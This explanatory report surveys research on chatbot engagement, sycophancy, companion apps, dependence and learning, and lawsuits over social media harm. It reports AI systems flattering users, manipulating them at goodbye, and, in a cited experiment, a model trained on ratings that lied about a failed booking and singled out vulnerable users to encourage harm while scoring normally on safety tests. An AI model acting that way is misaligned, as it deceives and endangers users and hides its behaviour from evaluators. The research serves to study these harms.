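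Developers can counter this with another signal, such as a measure of accuracy. If that measure scores the criticism 0.5 higher than the praise, the criticism has a slightly higher total score, and the chatbot praises the plan only 9% of the time. But if developers then halve the measure's weight, the chatbot praises the plan 54% of the time.

### An update that flattered too much

OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model ChatGPT used at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One of several changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

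Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But none of the company's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

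This account is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company that wrote it, though outsiders can't check how much each change contributed. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Fortune reported a comment by the journalist Kelsey Piper, who suggested that people probably prefer flattering answers when they compare two side by side but find them annoying when they are everywhere.

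If Piper is right, users' irritation offers some protection, because a company whose chatbot flatters everybody will soon get complaints, but it helps less if the chatbot flatters only the people who welcome it. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to train on users' thumbs-up ratings at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

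In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that training a chatbot on user ratings can teach it to mislead users or encourage harmful behavior. They repeatedly retrained a small model, which Meta had already trained to behave safely, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Simulated users gave it poor ratings for reporting the error, and after training it often told them that the booking had succeeded or questioned whether they should travel at all. In another setting, users said they were tempted to do things such as take drugs, and gave the chatbot good ratings for encouraging them. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to do so.

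The researchers then reran the second setting with a mix of users, most of whom rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from hints in their background, such as signs that they were gullible or dependent on it. It encouraged those users' harmful plans and behaved properly with almost everyone else. The retrained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test scores but did not reduce the harm much. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes left the chatbot with subtler forms of manipulation.

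Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward harm, and the hints made the vulnerable ones easy to find. The experiment therefore shows that training on approval can lead a chatbot to single out vulnerable users, but not how often commercial chatbots do so. It also shows one way that averages, like those in social media research, can hide harm, since this chatbot would satisfy 98 users in 100 while harming the other two.

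Flattery may also bring people back. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who talked to a sycophantic model rated it as more capable and more moral, and were more willing to use it again. The effect on trust held across different kinds of people. But participants only stated an intention to return, and GPT-4o's users soon tired of flattery they had liked in a short trial.

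Flattery may also make other people less appealing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. In one, researchers randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and tracked their attitudes to their relationships. If friends start to seem like more work than a chatbot that always agrees, users have another reason to return to it.

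### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how six popular companion apps reply. They had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and then say it was leaving. They did this 200 times per app and classified the replies.

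Five of the apps used tactics to keep the user from leaving in 37% of cases on average. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 27% on Character.ai and 14% on Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included hinting at something the user would miss and implying that the companion would suffer alone. The sixth app, Flourish, designed for mental wellness, used none of these tactics in 200 attempts.

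The audit can't show that the companies planned these replies. Users write many of the characters on Character.ai, and a model trained on romantic fiction may play a clingy partner even if no one asked it to. But Flourish's record shows that a company can avoid such replies, and the other companies profit from longer use whether or not they planned the replies.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The companion gave a randomly chosen reply, and participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

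| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

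The paper's headline figure, a rise in engagement of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages. Time spent rose about sixfold at most, which was only 82 extra seconds. Participants stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, while the other tactics worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. Among those who wrote at least one more message after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they wanted to go and 43% were polite about it; one offered to come back after eight in the evening.

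These tactics may cost a company more than they earn. In a further experiment, they made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it. A company that measured only session length would keep using the tactics, but it might drop them if it tracked its subscribers for a year. Needy and coercive lines provoked the strongest reaction, so the appeal to curiosity, which held people longest, may also provoke the least backlash.

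A farewell tactic can affect only people who say goodbye. On two AI companions built on recent language models, about 12% of conversations contained a farewell, but the share passed 50% in some of the longest ones. The tactic therefore has no chance to work in most conversations, but it reaches many of the people who are already most involved.

Critics of companion apps argue that the apps exploit attachment as well as attention. People keep scrolling a feed to see the next video, but a companion can also make them feel that someone would miss them. De Freitas and colleagues point to earlier research on Replika, whose users reported something like grief when the company removed erotic role-play from the app. Their reaction suggests that they wanted more than entertainment.

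The farewell experiment is weaker evidence of attachment, because participants had used the companion for only 15 minutes and guilt didn't explain why they stayed. It shows that people treat a machine with ordinary courtesy. Someone who had used a companion for two years might find the same plea to stay much harder to resist, or might have learned to ignore it. A companion company could test this by giving a random group of long-term users plain farewells for several months and comparing their app use with that of other long-term users.

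### What a long conversation is worth

Showing one more video costs a social media platform very little, but a chatbot's every reply uses a noticeable amount of computing power. A simple formula shows how this affects a company's incentives:

monthly profit from a user = fee + messages × (advertising income per message − cost per message)

ChatGPT Go, the cheaper of OpenAI's paid plans for individuals, launched in the United States at $8 a month. Suppose each message costs 0.5 cents to answer. Without advertising, the company makes $5.50 a month from a subscriber who sends 500 messages and loses $2 on one who sends 2,000. If advertisements bring in 0.7 cents a message, it makes $9 from the first subscriber and $12 from the second, so the heavier user becomes the more profitable one.

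The numbers are invented, but in January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because subscribers used it so much. A flat fee therefore discourages a company from stretching out conversations, but the company can still profit from making people attached, since subscribers who would miss the chatbot keep paying. The most profitable subscriber returns often enough to renew and asks for little each time. Long conversations also cost less for companion apps that run on small, cheap models.

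Businesses and software developers often pay by the amount of text a model processes. The seller earns more when they use the model more, as a television platform does when people watch longer, but these customers see the bill and have a reason to cut waste. The bill is a weaker check on a lonely person making small purchases inside a companion app. Most of the companion apps in the audit sold premium extras, and PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai also carried advertisements.

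### Advertising arrives in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, to adults in the United States on the free and Go plans. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system and that it was reaching 89 countries, though The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported 83 countries. OpenAI matches the ads to the current conversation and, depending on the user's country and settings, may also draw on earlier ones.

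Microsoft's Copilot carried ads before ChatGPT did, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). Google has tested them in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. In December, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reported that Google was hiring an engineering director to develop ads for its Gemini chatbot that would use clues from several messages at a time.

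Anthropic announced in February that Claude would stay free of advertising. The company's explanation, *Claude is a space to think*, argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would give a company a reason to get people to spend more time and return more often, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. The policy also serves as marketing, and Anthropic promoted Claude as ad-free in a Super Bowl campaign.

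OpenAI argues that advertising funds access for people who can't pay. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in Davos that the company's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’*, 2026). Students who can't afford a subscription do benefit.

Before ChatGPT began showing advertisements, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promised that they would not influence answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. It also stated, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." John Battelle, who writes about the technology business, was sceptical. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026), he pointed out that the company had reserved the right to add new formats, objectives and ways of buying advertisements.

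OpenAI has since used that freedom. In August it began accepting some ads for health and financial products, and *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) counted four changes to the ad rules since March. By October it was showing picture ads while users waited for ChatGPT to generate an image (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). None of these changes breaks the promise about answers, which OpenAI repeated in August.

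How OpenAI charges advertisers also affects what it has reason to encourage. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), advertisers in most campaigns now pay for clicks or for results such as sales. This resembles search advertising, where companies usually pay when someone looking for a product clicks on their link. OpenAI earns little from a user who spends an hour confiding in ChatGPT about a divorce but buys nothing, so it has less incentive to prolong such talk than to turn more conversations towards shopping.

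Advertising is still a small business for OpenAI. In August it was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, which is less than a dollar for each of the service's more than a billion weekly users. Meta earned more than $50 in 2025 for each of its daily users. If OpenAI closes much of that gap, it will face far more pressure to break its promise about time spent.

### What the laboratories measure

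In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it judges success less by time spent or clicks than by whether people leave having done what they came for. It considers less time in ChatGPT often a sign that the product worked. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as evidence of usefulness.

Return visits are also a form of engagement, and TikTok's engineers treated them as a way to get more daily users. An accountant who opens ChatGPT every morning and someone who can't get through the night without it each count as one daily user. A company can therefore keep its promise about time spent and still unintentionally train its model to encourage dependence.

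The same announcement introduced reminders that suggest a break during long sessions. In the example OpenAI published, one of the two buttons reads "Keep chatting", so the reminder is as easy to dismiss as TikTok's one-hour prompt. OpenAI did not say there how much the reminders reduce use. Outsiders need to know that, and how much weight training gives to users' approval, to judge whether the company's stated aims shape its product.

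### Where the comparison breaks down

Having friends who use a chatbot puts less pressure on a person to keep using it than having friends on social media does. A student who deletes ChatGPT still hears about parties. If her classmates write better essays with an assistant, she may feel obliged to use one too, but she could choose a competing product. People's reasons for staying with a particular companion chatbot are more personal, since it may remember months of conversation that a new one would lack. The weaker group effect should also make chatbots easier to study. An experiment that pays individuals to quit a product misses the effects that depend on other people using it, and these should be a smaller share of the total for a chatbot than for Instagram.

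Conversations with chatbots are also private. There are no likes for other people to count, and no stranger can join in to blackmail a teenager. But usually only the company can notice an alarming chat, whereas a friend who sees an alarming social media post can call the person who wrote it. Researchers can't see the chats either, so De Freitas and colleagues had to stage 1,200 goodbyes with chatbots themselves.

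Instagram can say that it only recommended a harmful video someone else made. A chatbot's developer has no outside author to blame, although users steer the conversation and often write the character a companion chatbot plays. The developer also has more power to fix harmful output, because Instagram can't rewrite what its users post. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering model from every user in about a day.

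Conversation also takes more effort than watching. Autoplay starts the next video without any action from the viewer, but a chatbot normally waits for another message, so the user can easily stop after each reply. Ending a reply with a hook such as "one more thing" makes the user less likely to stop there.

Heavy use of a general assistant may just be work. A programmer, for example, can spend eight hours a day using one. Economists working with OpenAI estimated that about 73% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans in mid-2025 were unrelated to work, but many of those asked for practical help, and the estimate doesn't separate out the heaviest users. Hours of use are a poor warning sign for social media and a worse one for chatbots, because the programmer's eight hours may be harmless, while forty minutes a night with a companion chatbot may replace the only phone call a lonely man used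 to make.

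## Do people become dependent on chatbots, and does it harm them?

Some people come to rely on chatbots for comfort, and a few say they are addicted. In the best trials so far, the average harm is small. Adults who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely. People who talked to a warm chatbot for a month became more attached to it, but their mental health was about the same as that of people who talked to a cold one.

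### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, adapted the deactivation experiment to chatbots. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to stop using AI. Between May and July 2026, about half of them, chosen at random, stayed off AI assistants for 14 days, and the rest stayed off for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each participant's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices.

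Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that took the long break. These participants also met more people in person and felt better supported by others. Their mood and general wellbeing did not measurably change, and they worked about as much as the other group. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although about three in ten participants had dropped out by then.

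The result is surprising because few participants used ChatGPT mainly for company. About four in five had used AI for social purposes at some point, but 84% used it most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that asking a chatbot often replaces asking a person. During the break, some participants got recipes from relatives or brainstormed with colleagues instead. But only 8% of those who described their social lives mentioned turning to people for help, and 42% noticed little or no change.

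The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. As in the social media trials, participants knew they were taking a break and may have expected it to help. About 26% of the one-day group failed to finish, against 14% of the two-week group, which had far more money at stake. If those who dropped out of the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the comparison exaggerates the benefit. The researchers also tested loneliness and mood as separate hypotheses. A simple correction for running two tests would raise the probability of a loneliness result this large arising by chance from 2.8% to 5.6%, just over the usual 5% limit.

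### A month with a warmer chatbot

Researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, studied how people are affected by a chatbot that acts as if it wants to be their friend. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*).

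A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers identified a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and showing an interest in the user. They made five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to extremely warm, by adding or subtracting this pattern while the model wrote. They randomly assigned each participant to one version, and to either personal or political topics.

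People enjoyed the warm versions more than the cold ones, but the difference shrank. On a 100-point scale, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging after the first conversation and 4 points more after the twentieth. Even so, the warm versions left people 6 points sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern in addiction, where people can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, while the warmest put some people off.

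The pattern of rising attachment and falling enjoyment appeared in 23% of participants. According to the study, one more person would develop it for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, which implies rates of roughly 25% and 21%. Warmth therefore explains only a small part of the pattern, and some people's ratings will have drifted that way by chance.

The chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to anxiety, depression or general wellbeing. The confidence interval for these outcomes combined ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any average effect over the month was probably tiny. But participants who discussed personal topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the personal conversations took up time without helping, because those participants ended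 up about as well as people who used the chatbot only once. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the once-only group.

The trial's ten minutes a day is also very different from talking to a companion until three in the morning. The trial shows that warmth can create attachment quickly, but it can't show the effects of years of attachment.

The three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* had 1,364 participants. Those with a flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, and those with a neutral chatbot rated theirs at 5.70. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Zhao and colleagues found that people socialised more when they gave up AI altogether. The two findings are compatible, because a neutral chatbot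 can replace a question to a friend just as easily as a flattering one.

### What heavy use can and cannot show

The best-known research is older and gives weaker evidence about cause and effect. In 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a pair of studies, and many reports said the studies showed that heavy ChatGPT use makes people lonely.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which participants were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one is better than having none. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly overall,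 but the season could explain this.

Random assignment does show that design affects use. People with the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 4.4 minutes for those using text. At equal amounts of use, the voice groups were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than the text group. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could choose any topic. These comparisons are less reliable than they look, because the assigned version affected how long people talked. Someone who spends six minutes with the text version may be keener on chatbots than someone who spends the same time with the engaging voice.

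Participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer finished the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely, dependent and sociable participants were at the start. This is only a correlation. A break-up during the month, for example, could have caused both the loneliness and the heavier use.

The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), shows that people vary widely in how much they use chatbots emotionally. Software searched more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection or requests for support, without anyone reading them. The researchers then examined about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Even in this group, most people rarely or never showed a given sign. Among the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly,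 and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. Over three months, most people's emotional use stayed level or declined, while a minority's grew.

Longer studies suggest that loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. When people used chatbots socially more than before, they later reported more emotional isolation on a single survey question. On a broader measure of social connection, greater chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls the possibility that chatbots worsen loneliness the more surprising and important finding, but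 the 2026 paper describes its analysis as exploratory and urges caution.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still deeply involved with their chatbots had lower wellbeing, and in the researchers' model, spending less time with people in person accounted for most of the link. However, the follow-up survey measured all three at the same time, so it is unclear which came first. About a quarter of those who answered the follow-up had stopped using Character.AI, so many people leave even an app built around relationships.

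The link may be strongest for people with few friends. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes related research in which users with limited social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower wellbeing. These people also have the most reason to seek company from a chatbot, so this finding also doesn't establish whether using companions lowered their wellbeing.

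### How many people are emotionally reliant?

Emotional reliance means depending on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that displaces other people or is hard to stop. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of it. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts the number at 1.2 million people a week.

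OpenAI calls its figures rough, and false alarms can inflate them, as they do in addiction questionnaires. If its method wrongly flagged one in a thousand users who aren't reliant, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. The method may also miss reliant people whose messages don't reveal it. And a weekly figure doesn't show whether the same people appear every week, or how many of them are worse off.

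Far more people turn to AI for comfort than show signs of relying on it. In the survey that preceded Kirk and colleagues' trial, 33% of British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, while 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. Counting only companion-app users would therefore miss most people who seek comfort from AI.

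People also take chatbots' advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes and then reported following its suggestions about health, careers and relationships. But it also cites evidence that people seldom adopt a chatbot's moral advice when the chatbot gives poor reasons for it.

### What people mean by chatbot addiction

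In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments to find out how people who call themselves addicted behave. They could assign 224 of the posts and comments to a main type of addiction.

| Type of use | Entries | What keeps people there |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 125 | Endless stories and characters that the user controls |
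| Companionship | 86 | Affection, validation and someone who is always available |
| Endless questioning | 13 | Pursuing one question after another |

Some role-players had long struggled with excessive daydreaming, and the chatbot made their daydreams more vivid. One person spent all day reading about invented characters and fell behind at school. People attached to companion chatbots more often had difficulty managing their emotions. Leaving can be hard for them, and Character.AI's account-deletion message discouraged it by warning users that they would lose "the love that we shared".

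Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described chatbots dominating the person's thoughts or behaviour, 32% described conflict with other parts of life, and 23% described failed attempts to cut back. The researchers searched for people discussing addiction, so these percentages don't show how common the problem is among users in general. The types are more useful for deciding what might help. A role-player may be able to replace the chatbot with writing or games, whereas someone who has lost their only confidant needs another person to talk to.

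Young adults who feel dependent on chatbots often mean that they rely on them habitually for everyday tasks. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25, and 74 of them, about a quarter, felt dependent. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. The others typically described using a chatbot several times a day, turning to it before trying to think, and handing over schoolwork or decisions. Dependent users differed from other users in how often they used chatbots, but not clearly in how long their sessions lasted.

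Critics doubt that "AI addiction" is a useful idea. Shen and colleagues report that these critics see too little evidence that heavy users suffer serious consequences or become unable to function. Milton and colleagues cite a related warning from Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) that criteria borrowed from drug addiction may lead to ordinary use being classified as a disorder. One item in a common questionnaire reads, "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available." A programmer whose job depends on a chatbot could truthfully agree without being addicted.

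This criticism is persuasive about questionnaires that cover only need, frequency or absorption, but less so about the Reddit users whose schoolwork suffered or who repeatedly failed to stop, since clinicians look for these same signs in other addictions. Researchers could address much of the objection by asking people what they have lost because of chatbot use.

Milton and colleagues' results complicate the criticism too, because the scales did not label ordinary users in this group as addicts. The young adults who felt dependent mostly disagreed with the statements on the dependence scales, and at least half rejected the statement "I rely too much on AI chatbots". The researchers conclude that the scales miss what young people mean by dependence. People may also use "dependent" as loosely as Instagram users use "addicted". The sample probably overrepresents people who use AI for work, because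 it came partly from a newsletter for interns and several of the researchers work at Microsoft.

### When chatbots help

Companion apps can relieve loneliness for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by a team including De Freitas, found that talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), reports that the companion helped more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-focused assistant, and that people still benefited over a week. They benefited mainly because they felt heard.

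The person in that comparison was a stranger, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot can replace a friend. In another study in the review, texting a randomly assigned fellow participant every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person. In a third, students who used a wellness companion for six weeks reported better wellbeing than students without one. Whether a product helps may depend on whether it is designed to support people or to keep them talking.

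Chatbots built for therapy have produced larger benefits. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave 106 American adults access to Therabot, a chatbot trained on examples of good therapy, for four weeks and put 104 others on a waiting list. Participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Among those with depression, symptom scores fell by about 6 points on a 27-point scale with Therabot and 2.6 points without it.

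That is a substantial difference, but a waiting list is an easy comparison because people on it know they are not being treated yet. The researchers also monitored conversations and could step in if someone was in danger, which the makers of general assistants don't normally do for each user. The trial therefore supports supervised treatment with a specially built chatbot much more than it supports confiding in a general assistant.

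These benefits can coexist with the small harms found in longer studies, since someone may feel better after every conversation and still lose touch with friends over a year. Kirk and colleagues saw part of this pattern. Warm chatbots lifted people's mood slightly after each conversation, but the effect shrank over the month and left no lasting improvement. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports a similar concern from researchers who studied companion users' social media posts. Still, an hour of relief each evening may be worthwhile for a housebound person with no one to call, even if they remain lonely.

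### Losing practice

General assistants carry a different risk, which is that people stop practising what the assistant does for them. One young adult in Milton and colleagues' study got better grades with AI but learned less. Another noticed their programming skills weakening as they spent more time checking code and less time writing it.

These are only impressions, but a trial in schools shows how using a chatbot can harm learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) randomly assigned classes with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students to practise mathematics with ordinary ChatGPT, with a version that gave hints, or without AI. Students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on an exam they took alone. Those with the hint version solved even more practice problems correctly,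 and scored about the same on the exam as those without AI. Students had often asked ordinary ChatGPT for the answer, so they skipped the work that would have taught them the method.

Newer trials of AI tutors have found opposite effects on learning. In Sierra Leone, teachers led classes in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) found that mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to lift a pupil from the middle of the class to above about 60% of it. The strongest pupils gained most. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same courses, taught by 30 instructors at an American university. It found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class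 to above only about 36% of it.

Teachers may explain much of the difference. In Sierra Leone they decided when pupils used the tutor and could notice who was copying, while a university student working alone can simply ask for the solution. The two trials also differed in age, subject and what the students would have had without the tutor, so this explanation needs a test. In a third trial, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found only small gains from Khan Academy with an AI tutor, similar to those from Khan Academy without one. Pupils seldom used the tutor, which may be why it made little difference.

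Adults can miss out on practice too. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Experienced professionals may also lose skills they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using software that spots growths. In examinations done without the software, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. The software wasn't a chatbot, and the patients may have differed between the two periods, but the result is a reason to check whether AI assistants have similar effects.

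Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Few people regret being unable to calculate square roots by hand. The loss matters more when someone needs the skill to notice the assistant's mistakes, or is still learning it. A lawyer who has drafted hundreds of contracts can let an assistant write the next one and still spot a bad clause, but a trainee may not know what to look for.

### Is the evidence as strong as it is for social media?

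For the average effect of leaving a product, the evidence on social media is much stronger.

| | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Largest deactivation experiment described here | About 35,000 adults for six weeks | 625 adults for two weeks |
| Average result | Mood improved by 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations | Loneliness fell by 0.10, with no measurable change in mood |
| Effects on whole groups | Facebook's staggered arrival at colleges | No comparable study |
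| Randomised changes to design | Chronological feeds, pauses and time limits | Warmth, flattery and voice |
| Children's mental health | Almost no trials under 16 | The main trials covered adults |

The numbers in the second row don't show that ChatGPT is worse for people than Facebook, because loneliness and mood are different outcomes. They also don't show that ChatGPT is better for their mood, because Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations. They could easily have missed an improvement as small as the one that followed leaving Facebook.

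Researchers can find out which features create attachment more easily with chatbots than with social media. Kirk and colleagues could make a chatbot warmer while keeping everything else about it the same, but an outside researcher can't give half of Instagram's users a different version of Instagram. Chatbots change so quickly, though, that even a well-run trial may describe a product that hardly anyone still uses. The ChatGPT model that Fang and colleagues tested came out in 2024, and people now use far more capable assistants.

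The experiments also provide the least evidence about the people who cause the most concern. Someone who will give up ChatGPT for $40 a week probably doesn't consider a chatbot their closest friend, and the deaths alleged in lawsuits are far too rare for a trial of 2,000 people to measure. A useful next study would pay regular users of companion apps to take a month off, with support for anyone who became distressed. Researchers need to study teenagers too. Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half used one at least a few times a month.

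## How do courts divide the blame between user and company?

A court hearing an injury claim has to decide what a product did to one person, whereas a randomised trial estimates its average effect. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Instagram and YouTube had contributed to a young woman's illness, and awarded her $6 million. Families and states are now bringing similar claims against chatbot companies, which can't so easily argue that somebody else wrote the harmful words.

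### Carelessness, defects and causes

A person who sues for negligence must show that the company owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would, and harmed them as a result. A person who sues over a product defect doesn't have to prove carelessness. In California, they can instead show that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or that the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Under either type of claim, a company can also be liable for failing to warn people of a danger.

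Courts developed product-defect law for objects such as cars and power tools, and they disagree about whether it covers apps. Carolyn Kuhl, the judge overseeing the Los Angeles cases, dismissed the product-defect claims in 2023 but let the negligence claims continue. Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the parallel federal cases, ruled the same year that some individual features, such as parental controls, could count as products.

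Both theories require proof of causation. California jurors ask whether the company's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning that a reasonable person would think it contributed in more than a remote or trivial way. Lawyers writing for Thomson Reuters (2026) point out that the conduct need not be the only cause. But the standard instruction usually adds that conduct isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

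Suppose a girl who lives with violence at home would have been mildly depressed without an app, but sleepless nights using it make her depression severe. The app's design could be a substantial factor in the worsening, and the company would owe damages only for that part. It couldn't avoid liability by showing that a happier child would have coped, because defendants are generally responsible for the harm they cause even when the injured person was unusually vulnerable.

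### K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube

The Los Angeles plaintiff, known in court as K.G.M. and in press reports as Kaley, was 20 at trial. She started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, two years below Instagram's minimum age, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). She testified that she constantly compared herself with others, used beauty filters, and ran to the school bathroom to check her likes. She developed depression and body dysmorphia, in which people fixate on flaws they see in their appearance.

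Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, argued that the plaintiff's home life explained her illness. Her medical records indicated emotional and physical abuse, and her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. This was good evidence that the apps weren't the only cause, but the jury could find for her without deciding that they were. Her lawyers relied on the companies' internal documents. In one, Meta staff wrote that to succeed with teenagers "we must bring them in as tweens".

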